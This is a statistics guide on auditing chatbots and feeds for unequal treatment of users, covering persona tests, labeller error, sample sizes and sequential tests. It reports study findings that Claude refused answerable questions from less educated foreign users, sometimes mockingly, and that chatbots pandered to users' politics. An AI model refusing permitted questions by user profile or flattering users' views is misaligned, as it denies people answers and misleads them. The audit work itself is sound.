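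Completeness also matters in answers about elections. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue sent questions about voting to the default chatbots of six companies. It assessed whether the answers were clear, complete and up to date, and whether their quality changed when the user wrote in Spanish.

For the loan audit, suppose the auditor has collected 40 answers for each persona. The table shows how many of those answers mention each statement.

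| Statement | Age 33 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Low first-year rate | 38 | 36 |
| Money within two days | 30 | 24 |
| One skipped payment a year | 26 | 26 |
| Free early repayment | 28 | 30 |
| No collateral | 22 | 20 |
| **All advantages** | **144** | **136** |
| Rate can rise | 34 | 36 |
| Late-payment fee | 22 | 30 |
| Interest on skipped payments | 6 | 20 |
| Effect on credit record | 18 | 28 |
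| Total cost | 8 | 26 |
| **All risks** | **88** | **140** |

The 33-year-old hears an average of 2.2 of the five risks per answer (88/40), and the 60-year-old hears 3.5 (140/40), a gap of 1.3. They hear nearly the same number of advantages, 3.6 and 3.4 respectively.

The individual rows are more informative than the totals. Both customers usually learn that the rate can rise, but the younger one seldom learns the total cost. The option to skip a payment appears in 26 of the 33-year-old's answers, and the interest on skipped payments in only 6. At least 20 answers therefore mention the option without the interest, which is misleading even though the option exists.

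A Jaccard index would miss all of this if the auditor first combined each persona's 40 answers into one set. Every statement appears at least once for both customers, so the two sets are identical and J is 1. The auditor can avoid this by comparing individual answers or by counting how often each statement appears.

### Separating length and tone from substance

The 60-year-old hears 6.9 statements per answer and the 33-year-old 5.8, so part of the gap in the number of risks mentioned could come from length alone. Risks make up 38% of the statements the 33-year-old hears. At that share, an answer with 6.9 statements would contain about 2.6 risks. About 0.4 of the 1.3-risk gap therefore comes from length and 0.9 from the choice of statements.

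The auditor should still report the full 1.3, because the older customer does learn about more risks. The breakdown helps explain the cause, which matters because an assistant that writes less for younger people needs a different remedy from one that leaves out the total cost.

Chatbots may also adjust their wording to match the user's. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared replies from Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, both now superseded, with human replies in the same conversations. All eight versions of Llama 3 used a smaller share of new words than people did. If the 60-year-old writes cautiously and the chatbot borrows those cautious words, a classifier may use them to identify which replies went to that customer, even if both customers learn the same facts.

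To avoid this, the auditor can replace each answer with its ten inventory scores and run the classifier on those. In the table, even a single rule works fairly well. Guessing "60" whenever an answer mentions the total cost, and "33" otherwise, is right for 26 of the older customer's answers and 32 of the younger one's, or 72.5% in total. That result can't depend on tone or length of wording. (An auditor who picks the best of ten rules should test it on new answers, since the winner will look better than it is.)

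Tone needs its own score, because a correct answer can still be insulting. In one of the examples below, a chatbot replied in mock broken English to a user with poor English, but its answer would get a perfect accuracy score because it correctly identified a bar graph.

### Subtracting the noise floor

The auditor can find the noise floor by running several more batches of 40 answers as same-persona controls. If the average number of risks differs between these batches by up to 0.4 in either direction, a gap of 1.3 is well outside the noise. But there is no reason to subtract 0.4 from 1.3, because chance could have made the measured gap larger or smaller.

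Measures that can't be negative need different treatment, because chance always pushes them up. The number of statements on which two answers differ is an example. If the assistant chose each statement independently at the rates in the table, an answer to the 33-year-old and an answer to the 60-year-old would differ on 4.25 of the ten statements on average. That sounds like strong evidence of unequal treatment. But two answers to the 33-year-old would differ on 3.66, and two answers to the 60-year-old on 3.92. The calculation is

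4.25 − ½ (3.66 + 3.92) = 0.46

so almost 90% of the apparent difference is chance. The same correction applies to Jaccard distances (1 − J), total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the controls should contain as many answers as the real comparison.

### Differences in accuracy and refusals

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and counted correct answers. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all since superseded, on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

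In the most carefully matched experiment, the biographies in each pair used very similar language, listed the same hobbies, and differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of science questions answered correctly.

| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
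| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Lowering an Iranian user's level of education reduced Claude's score by 25.5 points, compared with 2.4 points for an American user. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this experiment, but its score was two to three points lower with less educated users in another.

Llama 3's scores give another reason to compare the two personas directly rather than with a neutral baseline. The model scored 14 points lower for the less educated American than for the user with no biography, and 21 points lower for the more educated American. The 14-point drop would look like discrimination without the second comparison. Adding any biography seems to have made this small model perform worse, and the effect of education went in opposite directions for the two nationalities.

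A similar problem affects *The Personalization Trap*, in which Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding with different user profiles in memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since superseded, scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with privileged users and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones, so most of the loss came from having any profile. The researchers also reported a flip rate, the share of answers that changed when they added a profile. This is useful alongside accuracy, which stays the same if a profile corrects one answer and spoils another. Before scoring, nine people reviewed the test's 42 questions, and the researchers removed nine questions whose right answer could reasonably depend on the user.

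An accuracy score can also hide the difference between a wrong answer and no answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted refusals separately. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8% from more educated foreign users and 3.0% from less educated Americans. It refused to tell a less educated Russian user which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when the question came without a biography, so the refusal withheld an answer the model was able to give.

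These biographies were deliberately extreme. The less educated Russian, Alexei, introduced himself in broken English and talked about fishing and old cars. The researchers acknowledge that such caricatures may exaggerate the effects.

More natural cues produced smaller differences. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, which are also superseded, then answered yes-or-no questions about medicine, law, government benefits and politics, or recommended a salary. The researchers compared the answers across the demographic groups of the people in the original conversations.

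They calculated two scores, sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is the percentage of questions on which a model's responses differ significantly between two groups. Bias is the average difference in one direction, such as towards seeing a doctor. If a model recommends a doctor significantly more often to women than to men on 25 of 100 questions, and significantly less often on another 25 by the same amounts, its sensitivity is 50% and its bias is zero.

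In some subjects, more than half of the questions showed a statistically significant difference between Black and White users or between women and men. The researchers measured the probability of "yes" rather than whether the answer flipped, so these differences don't mean that the models gave the groups opposite answers. With thousands of conversations per question, even a small shift in probability can be significant. About 5% of questions would show a significant difference by chance alone. The models were also especially uncertain about the medical and legal questions.

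The bias scores were small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. On the yes/no questions, the charts for race and gender show effects of roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, and a shift of 0.1 would move a probability from 50% to 52.5%. The direction of some effects is still worrying. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although gender was irrelevant to eligibility. Older people were less likely than younger people with the same symptoms to be told to see a doctor.

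Kearney and colleagues attribute the differences to the way people write, but the topics of the conversations could also be responsible, since the study controlled only for their general type. Some users may also have stated their identity. The study measured consistency rather than accuracy, so it can't show which group received better information.

### Differences in recommendations

A request for recommendations usually has no right answer, so researchers compare the lists that different users receive. Kantharuban and colleagues used the mean share, which is the percentage of residents who belong to the user's racial group, averaged over all the recommended places. If a chatbot suggests two neighbourhoods whose residents are 60% and 30% Black, the mean share for a Black user is 45%. The percentages come from government statistics, so nobody has to judge whether a neighbourhood is stereotypical.

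When Llama 3.1 70B's response cited a Black user's race as an influence on its suggestions, the mean share was 55%, compared with 7% when the request gave no sign of race. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro were 47% and 11%. The two models were similar by this measure, but Llama's suggestions covered far fewer neighbourhoods. Normalised entropy captures that difference, ranging from 0 if a model always names the same place to 1 if it spreads its suggestions evenly. For users who said they were Black, Llama scored 0.11 and Gemini 0.53. The actual distribution of Black residents scored 0.77.

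The chatbots also gave different reasons for their recommendations. Even when the requests varied only in dialect, explanations of university recommendations emphasised lenient admissions for Hispanic users and part-time work opportunities for Black users. Comparing only the lists would miss this difference. All seven chatbots in the study date from 2024 and have been superseded.

*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jaccard index to compare recommended brands. The researchers added one of ten buyer descriptions, such as a London small-business owner, to requests such as "best CRM software", and ran each combination ten times. The 2,000 runs used GPT-5.4 mini, at two levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer generations have superseded both models. The researchers all work for Unusual,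 a company in this market, and conclude that brands should write separate content for each kind of buyer. Readers therefore have reason to check their calculations closely.

| Model | J, same persona | J, different personas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | 0.467 | 0.346 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 0.505 | 0.343 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.424 | 0.222 | −0.20 |

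Lists for different buyer personas overlapped less than lists for the same persona, and none of the three differences is likely to be due to chance. However, the two columns aren't quite comparable. To compare different personas, the researchers used the brands from all ten of each persona's runs. To compare a persona with itself, they split its ten runs into two sets of five.

This matters because sets built from more answers overlap more, even when nothing else changes. If every brand in a pool has a 20% chance of appearing in each answer, two sets built from five answers each have a Jaccard index of about 0.51, and two sets built from ten each have about 0.81. The same-persona figures are therefore probably too low, and the persona's true effect is probably larger than reported.

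In their audit, Jack and colleagues report that up to 75% of mid-market brands changed with the persona, compared with 20–29% of category leaders. They didn't subtract a noise floor (the variation between runs with the same persona) from these figures, because the same-persona results for each tier of brands were too noisy. Across all brands, the Jaccard distance between identical buyers was about three-quarters of the distance between different buyers, or slightly more. Much of the 75% could therefore be chance, and small brands may appear less consistently across runs.

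### Differences in political framing

Political answers can differ in emphasis and confidence even when they contain the same facts. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 play users with five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left. Each simulated user argued with a chatbot about immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone, and the researchers repeated each combination 100 times. They tested ChatGPT and Grok in early 2026, and the makers of both have since released newer models.

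*AI Pandering*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. The effects were strongest for extreme and confrontational users.

The difference in confidence is the most useful of these findings for an auditor. Agreement is ambiguous because the liberal and conservative personas held different views. A chatbot that always says vaccines are safe will agree with a user who believes this and disagree with one who doesn't, without adapting to either. When the claim stays fixed, as it does in a fact inventory, a change in confidence must come from something about the conversation. It may not come from the user's perceived politics, though, because the personas also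 made different arguments.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

Auditors often use a language model to judge whether an answer mentions a risk, recommends a brand or agrees with the user. The model's mistakes can hide a real difference between two users' answers or create a false one.

Errors that affect both personas equally blur the difference. Let t be the share of real mentions that the labeller catches and f the share of omissions that it wrongly records as mentions. Then

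measured gap = (t − f) × true gap

With t at 90% and f at 10%, the 1.3-risk gap in the loan example shrinks to 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04.

Unequal errors are more dangerous. Suppose the assistant mentions three risks per answer to both customers, but words them as plain warnings for the 60-year-old and breezily for the 33-year-old. If the labeller catches 95% of the plain warnings and 75% of the breezy ones, it will report 2.85 risks per answer for the older customer and 2.25 for the younger. The 0.6 gap comes entirely from the labeller's errors. With the error rates reversed, the labeller could hide a real gap. Collecting more answers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

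Such errors are a realistic concern. Research reviewed by Kearney and colleagues found that language software performs worse, or with a consistent bias, at tasks such as detecting hate speech when the text is in African American English. If the software mostly errs by labelling harmless posts as hateful, a feed with more posts in that dialect will appear more hateful than it is. In the political audit, GPT-4o classified each simulated user from their opening message and mainly confused the two conservative personas with each other. A labeller with that weakness would understate differences between two kinds of conservative more than differences between left and right.

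That audit also used the simulated users as judges. Each ended the conversation with one codeword to signal that it had convinced the chatbot, or another to signal that it never would. The judge therefore changed with the persona, so if DeepSeek uses the first codeword more readily when playing a populist than when playing a centrist, the populists will seem to receive more agreement even if the chatbot treats everyone alike.

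Blind human checks can reveal this kind of error. The auditor draws a random sample of answers from each persona, removes ages, names and other clues, and shuffles the answers. Two people then label them without seeing the persona or the automatic label, and settle their disagreements. The auditor uses their labels to calculate the automatic labeller's error rates separately for each persona. In the breezy-style example, people might find 60 mentions of risks in each sample, of which the labeller had caught 57 for the older customer and 45 for the younger. The overall rate of 85% (102 of 120) would look acceptable and hide this difference.

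If the error rates differ, the auditor can improve the labelling instructions and check again on new answers, or correct each persona's result:

corrected share = (measured share − f) / (t − f)

Hiding which user received a reply from the people labelling it sometimes works imperfectly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues labelled refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% of those to more educated users. Some of those replies mentioned the user's village or his fishing, so a labeller could have guessed who had received them even with the biography removed.

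Some designs avoid judgement by restricting the output to multiple-choice answers, yes/no probabilities or census figures, which need little or no labelling, but customers don't ask for loan advice in that form. People can label the whole loan audit, because checking its 80 answers against ten statements takes 800 yes/no decisions. The auditor can use the language model to label a larger study once its labels have matched the human ones equally well for both customers.

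## Choosing the sample size and the statistical test

Forty answers per persona were enough to show that the assistant seldom tells the 33-year-old the total cost, because the gap was very large (20% of answers against 65%). Smaller gaps need many more answers, and an auditor who doesn't calculate how many may run a study with little chance of detecting them. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes that calculating the sample size in advance is routine in the empirical sciences but rare in the evaluation of language models, where the number of questions usually depends on the available dataset.

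The sample size depends on the false-positive rate, the statistical power, and the size of the difference the test should detect. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of that size if it exists. A 5% false-positive rate and 80% power are conventional, but choosing the size of the difference takes judgement. It should be the smallest difference that would matter to customers, which may be smaller than the one the auditor expects.

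### Independent answers

Suppose the bank updates its assistant, and the new version mentions the late-payment fee in 15% of answers to the 60-year-old and 10% of answers to the 33-year-old. If every answer comes from a fresh conversation, the number of answers needed for each persona is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The formula measures the gap in standard errors, the standard error being the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The extra 0.84 makes the true gap large enough for this to happen in 80% of studies. With the loan figures,

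n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 683

so the auditor needs about 683 answers per persona, or 1,366 in total. With only 40 per persona, the chance of detecting this gap would be about 10%.

Halving the gap between two rates roughly quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Distinguishing 10% from 12.5% takes about 2,500 answers per persona. The required sample also depends on the rates themselves, because yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the rate is near 50%. Distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 answers per persona.

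### Matched prompts and McNemar's test

The auditor can write hundreds of different loan questions and ask the assistant each one once as each customer, instead of asking one question hundreds of times. Suppose the pairs of answers turn out as follows.

| | 33-year-old hears about the fee | 33-year-old doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **60-year-old hears about the fee** | 5% | 10% |
| **60-year-old doesn't** | 5% | 80% |

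The overall rates are still 15% and 10%. In 85% of pairs, both customers hear about the fee or neither does, so these pairs don't favour either customer. The other 15% are discordant pairs, in which only one customer hears about it. McNemar's test asks whether the discordant pairs lean in one direction more than chance would explain. If b is the number that favour one customer and c the number that favour the other, the statistic is

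(b − c)² / (b + c)

and the result is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84. With 47 pairs in one direction and 23 in the other, it is 24²/70, or about 8.2.

The number of pairs needed depends on D, the share of discordant pairs, and d, the gap between the two rates:

N = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)]² / d²

This is a rearrangement of Connor's formula, which NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* uses. With D at 15% and d at 5%, it gives about 469 pairs, or 938 answers, nearly a third fewer than the 1,366 above.

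Pairing reduces the sample needed only because the two answers in a pair are correlated. Some questions lead the assistant to mention fees whoever is asking, and comparing two answers to the same question removes that source of variation. If the answers in a pair were unrelated, the overall rates of 15% and 10% would make 22% of pairs discordant, and the auditor would need about 689 pairs, slightly more than without pairing. An auditor who repeats one question therefore gains nothing by matching the first answer for one customer with the first answer for the other. Pairing can reduce power if the outcomes are negatively correlated, as when two accounts compete for the same limited supply of an advertisement.

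Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, worked through this calculation with data from an audit of how employers treat applicants with a misdemeanour arrest. They warn that the share of discordant pairs is hard to know in advance and that power falls as that share rises. In the loan example, the audit would need 626 pairs instead of 469 if the share were 20% instead of 15%. The auditor can estimate the share in a small pilot and plan for a somewhat higher figure. They also cover audits with more than two personas, which need Cochran's Q test. Outcomes with several categories, such as "recommends the loan", "advises against it" and "neither", need the Stuart–Maxwell test.

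Some researchers publish their power calculations before they collect data. An entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry (AEA RCT Registry, 2022) gives the minimum detectable effect under McNemar's test for a study of whether unemployment specialists respond equally to Czech and Roma people. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

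Missing data shrink a paired sample more than an unpaired one, because a pair with one missing half drops out of the test. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the example of 100 pairs, of which 10 lose both members and 20 lose one. An unpaired analysis could use the remaining 160 units, while a paired one could use only 140. Someone auditing a chatbot can usually resend a failed request, but an auditor whose TikTok account is banned halfway through a run can't easily replace the account.

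### Many items from one account

The calculations so far assume that each answer is independent of the others. Items in a recommender's feed aren't, because an account that happens to receive one video about debt becomes more likely to receive another. The usual measure of this dependence is the intra-account correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between two items from the same account. With m items per account, the required number of items grows by a factor called the design effect:

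design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose an auditor of the bank's video feed wants to detect the same gap, with fees mentioned in 10% of the videos shown to one age group and 15% of those shown to the other. If each account is shown 100 videos and ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. The auditor then needs about 4,064 videos per age group instead of 683, which means 41 accounts per group.

| Videos per account | Accounts for each age |
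|---|---|
| 1 | 683 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 35 |

Running each account ten times longer, from 100 videos to 1,000, reduces the number of accounts needed per age by only six. No length of run would bring that number below 35, because a longer run measures one account more precisely but doesn't reduce the variation between identical accounts. An auditor with a fixed budget is generally better off with more accounts and shorter runs, provided the runs are long enough for the platform to adapt.

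The audit of advertising to minors on TikTok by Solarova and colleagues illustrates the problem. It used one account for each combination of age and interest and tested each ad as an independent draw. For the adult fitness account, 58 of 301 formal ads matched its interest, compared with 19 of 214 for the other two adult accounts. If the ads are treated as independent, the gap is 3.3 standard errors, which is highly significant. With a ρ of 0.05, it is only 0.9 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The results for creator ads hold up much better. For the minor's gaming account, 41 of 44 ads matched, compared with none of 193 for the other minors, and this gap would still be more than seven standard errors with the same ρ.

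However, the figure of 0.05 is only an assumption, and researchers can't estimate the actual value from the audit's data. They need at least two identical accounts to measure how much such accounts differ, which is another reason to run same-persona controls.

Very small samples cause a separate problem. Solarova and colleagues found only one significant result for minors' formal ads, 3 matches in 7 against 2 in 21. Their test uses an approximation that works poorly with so few ads, and it gives a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference) of about 0.046. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements directly, gives 0.08, so the result isn't significant even if the ads are independent.

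In a chatbot audit, answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the prompt is the unit of analysis, as the account is in a recommender audit. Jack and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap clustered by prompt in their study of brand recommendations. This method repeatedly draws a new set of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result to see how much it varies. But the 400 runs on Claude came from only four prompts, which can form 35 different sets. The researchers give the effective sample size as four, and a confidence interval based on so few prompts is a rough guide at best.

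### Estimating power by simulation

Real audits often have several layers of dependence at once, such as answers within prompts within days, and no simple formula covers them. An auditor can simulate the study instead:

1. Write a program that generates artificial answers, with a chosen gap between the personas and realistic variation between prompts, accounts and days.
2. Generate one dataset of the planned size and run the planned test on it.
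3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
4. Change the number of prompts or accounts until the power reaches 80%.

Repeating the simulation with the gap set to zero is a useful check on the test. About 5% of the results should then be significant, and a much higher share means that the test does not account for some of the dependence.

*Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) describes this approach for POPROX News, a news recommender built for research. For chatbots, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) warns that repeated queries count as fewer independent observations than the number of queries. It recommends combining simulation with mixed models, which estimate the variation between prompts separately from the variation between answers. It reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends the same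 combination. The simulation is only as good as its assumptions about variation, so the auditor should base these on a pilot.

### Reading a result of "no significant difference"

The audit of X found no significant effect of location on political posts. The outcome was the For You feed's share of political posts minus the Following feed's share. Signalling a more urban location changed this difference by an estimated −1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.86 to 0.46.

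The interval reveals how sensitive the test was. It is 4.32 points wide, and a 95% interval spans 2 × 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error is about 1.10 points. The minimum detectable effect is

(1.96 + 0.84) × 1.10 ≈ 3.1 points

If a more urban location lowered the outcome by 2 points, the study would have had only about a 44% chance of detecting it. That effect would not be trivial, since the For You feed contained only about 5.4 points more political content than the Following feed.

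The minimum detectable effect is most useful before a study, and the interval is more informative afterwards. The X audit's interval includes a reduction of 3.86 points, so the audit did not rule out every effect larger than its minimum detectable effect of 3.1 points. The interval does exclude increases of more than about half a point.

Low power also makes significant results less reliable, because a significant estimate from an underpowered study probably exaggerates the effect, according to *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments. In the X audit, declaring an older age increased the outcome for toxic posts by 0.80 points. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes this as roughly a 70% rise on a baseline of 1.15. The standard error was about 0.40, so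 an estimate had to be above about 0.78 or below about -0.78 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.4, a significant positive estimate would have to be at least about 0.78, nearly double the true effect.

### Showing that a difference is small

A bank that wants to show that its assistant treats ages alike needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The test starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as a tolerance, and the data must show that it is smaller. In the most common version:

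1. Before collecting data, choose the largest difference that would be acceptable.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. (Using 90% here gives a 5% false-positive rate, because the test checks each end of the interval separately.)
3. Declare the two treatments equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

For location and political posts on X, the 90% interval runs from about −3.5 to 0.1. With a tolerance of 2 points, the result is inconclusive because it shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

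Showing that two personas receive equivalent treatment can require many answers. Suppose the assistant's true rate of mentioning the late-payment fee is 10% for both customers. The auditor would need about 617 answers per persona for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 percentage points, and about 3,850 to show that it is under 2. The tolerated gap should be based on what customers could reasonably accept, because a bank that sets it after seeing the data can nearly always choose one large enough to pass.

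When an audit finds no differences in n independent pairs of requests, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Suppose an auditor sends 300 independent pairs to check whether an assistant ever refuses to discuss a loan with one customer but not the other, and finds no such case. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The audit is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 1%, which could mean 2,000 people at a bank with 200,000 customers. This limit applies only to the kinds of request tested, so 300 copies of one question would not show what happens with others.

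The task is harder when the auditor compares whole feeds, which may differ in any of many categories. Computer scientists study this problem as closeness testing. Huleihel and Refael's tolerant test is one version, with an acceptable difference, ε₁, and a larger one, ε₂, that the test must catch, each measured as the sum of the gaps in all categories. The simplest case sets ε₁ to zero and requires the test to catch any difference of at least ε. For k categories and independent items, the number of items needed is then proportional to the larger of

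k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and k^(1/2) / ε²

With ε at 0.2, this gives a sample size of about 79 for ten subjects and about 3,970 for 10,000 individual videos, before multiplying by a constant. Grouping videos into a few subjects before the test cuts the sample about fiftyfold, but the test can no longer detect differences within a subject. A test that allows for a small difference needs a larger sample, which grows almost in proportion to the number of categories.

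Huleihel and Refael extend closeness testing to feeds in which each item depends on the one before. The auditor then has to see every type of content in the feeds often enough to learn what usually follows it, so a rare type can determine how long the whole audit takes.

### Testing many differences

An auditor who tests many differences will find some significant by chance. Of the X audit's 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were significant at the 5% level. If no effect existed, the average would be 12.6, and if the tests were also independent, 26 would be almost four standard deviations above it. But the tests overlap, which makes unusually high and low counts more common without changing the average, so 26 is less surprising than it seems.

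The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as in the earlier example of 20 pairs of customers. To test all ten loan statements, the auditor would require a p-value below 0.005 for each. Detecting the same gap in the late-payment fee would then take about 1,160 answers per persona instead of 683.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which the X researchers used, is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with a limit of 0.05/n, the second with 2 × 0.05/n and so on, where n is the number of tests. The auditor then counts the largest p-value within its limit, and all smaller ones, as significant. In the X audit's 18 pooled tests, no p-value was within its limit. The two smallest were 0.024 and 0.031, well above their limits of 0.0028 and 0.0056.

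It is often better to choose one main outcome in advance, such as the number of risks mentioned, and treat the rest as exploratory. The main test then needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and the ten separate statements can still show where any gap comes from.

Varying more than one attribute doesn't always require more answers. The auditor can divide the 1,366 answers equally among four customers (a man and a woman at each age) and use all of them both to compare the ages and to compare men with women. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley and colleagues, 2025) provides methods for calculating sample sizes for such designs. But if the auditor wants to know whether age matters more for women than for men, detecting a five-point difference between the two age effects takes about four times as many answers as detecting a five-point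 effect of age itself. The number of combinations also doubles with every yes-or-no attribute added.

Joint tests, such as the X audit's F-tests, help when effects may differ in direction between personas. Each F-test covered 42 estimates, one for each combination of 14 personas and three signals. The F-statistic averages about 1 when there are no effects, and here it ranged from 1.49 for polarising posts to 2.02 for left-leaning ones. A joint test can detect a pattern too weak to show in any single estimate, but it can't identify which personas account for it.

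These F-tests also rely on standard errors estimated from groups of at most 20 accounts. With so few accounts behind each of 42 estimates, such tests can reject a true null hypothesis too often. The researchers assigned the signals at random within each persona, so they could check the result with a permutation test.

### Permutation tests within blocks

The auditor can use a permutation test, which relies on the random assignment of birth dates to accounts, to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce. If age has no effect, each account would have received the same feed whichever birth date the auditor had given it, so the labels "33" and "60" are interchangeable. The auditor shuffles the labels thousands of times and recalculates the difference between the two groups each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed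 one.

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) used a permutation test in AdFisher, a program that tests how Google's ads respond to a user's behaviour and settings. They rejected tests that treat ads as independent draws because their simulated users shared the same pool of ads and advertisers' budgets, so an ad shown to one could affect what remained for another. A permutation test is still valid here because it relies only on the random assignment.

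They could run only ten browsers at once, and the ads changed over time, so they ran the browsers in blocks of ten, randomly assigned half of each block to each treatment, and shuffled the treatment labels only within a block. This compares each browser only with others that ran at the same time, however long the experiment lasts. For the bank's video feed, a block could be a week's batch of ten accounts, five of each age.

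The number of possible shuffles limits what a small study can show. Ten browsers can form two groups of five in 252 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/252. The TikTok age audit had three pairs, and in all three the profiling effect on creator ads was higher for the minor than for the adult. Swapping the labels within each pair gives eight arrangements, so this result would happen by chance one time in eight. This test could not have shown at the 5% level that TikTok profiles minors more closely than adults, however many ads each account received. The audit would have needed at least five pairs, all differing in the direction predicted beforehand.

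AdFisher can also search for differences that nobody anticipated. It trains a classifier to predict each browser's treatment from the ads the browser received, then runs the permutation test with the classifier's accuracy on new data as the test statistic.

Datta and colleagues set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page and had browsers visit job sites. Simulated men saw ads from a career-coaching agency that promised large salaries more often than simulated women did. Three later versions of the experiment found no significant difference. The researchers labelled these results "inconclusive" rather than "fair" because they don't claim that their method will detect every effect. Using more browsers would not solve every problem, since Google might have noticed that they all shared an IP address and stopped varying the ads.

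### Stopping early

The usual 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test at a sample size fixed in advance. Auditors may want to check the results as they arrive, especially if each answer costs money or customers may be suffering harm in the meantime. An auditor who tests after every tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false alarm.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that allows the auditor to look after every observation. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. In the loan audit, the gambler could stake a third of the current sum on each new pair of answers:

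- If only the 60-year-old hears about the late-payment fee, the sum grows by a third.
- If only the 33-year-old hears about it, the sum shrinks by a third.
- If both or neither hear about it, the sum stays the same.

If the assistant treats the customers alike, gains and losses are equally likely and the gambler can't expect to profit. The probability that the sum ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the game continues. The auditor can therefore stop and report a difference as soon as the sum reaches $20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

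If 10% of pairs favour the older customer and 5% the younger, this gambler would reach $20 after roughly 370 pairs on average, while McNemar's test needs 469 for 80% power. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the gambler happens to use the best possible stake and bet in the right direction. A real auditor knows neither, so Chugg and colleagues use a rule that adjusts the stake according to past results, which takes extra pairs. Some runs will also last much longer than the average. If a run stops early, the gap measured at that point will tend to be too large, for the same reason that small studies with significant results tend to overstate effects.

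Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated permutation tests on data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. The permutation tests were occasionally faster when they were not corrected for repeated testing, but only with a very high false-positive rate. Correcting them made them slower than betting in most cases. The researchers did not compare betting with other sequential tests, so the experiments show only that it outperforms a method not designed for continuous checking.

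The method can include a tolerance, ε, so that it reports only differences larger than ε. The expected number of observations then depends on 1/(Δ − ε)² instead of 1/Δ², where Δ is the true difference. For a true gap of 5 points and a tolerance of 3, this makes the audit at least six times as long. Betting can also handle a system that changes during the audit, which would be useful for a bank that updates its assistant every few weeks. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the test still detected the unfairness while keeping false alarms below the chosen rate.

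The guarantee requires each bet to be fair if there is no unequal treatment, and that condition fails if the auditor bets on every video in a feed. If the 60-year-old's account drifts by chance into videos about debt, the auditor could keep winning on one video after another even though the platform ignores age. For the bank's video feed, the auditor should place one bet per pair of accounts, based on each account's whole run.

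## Choosing which user attributes to vary

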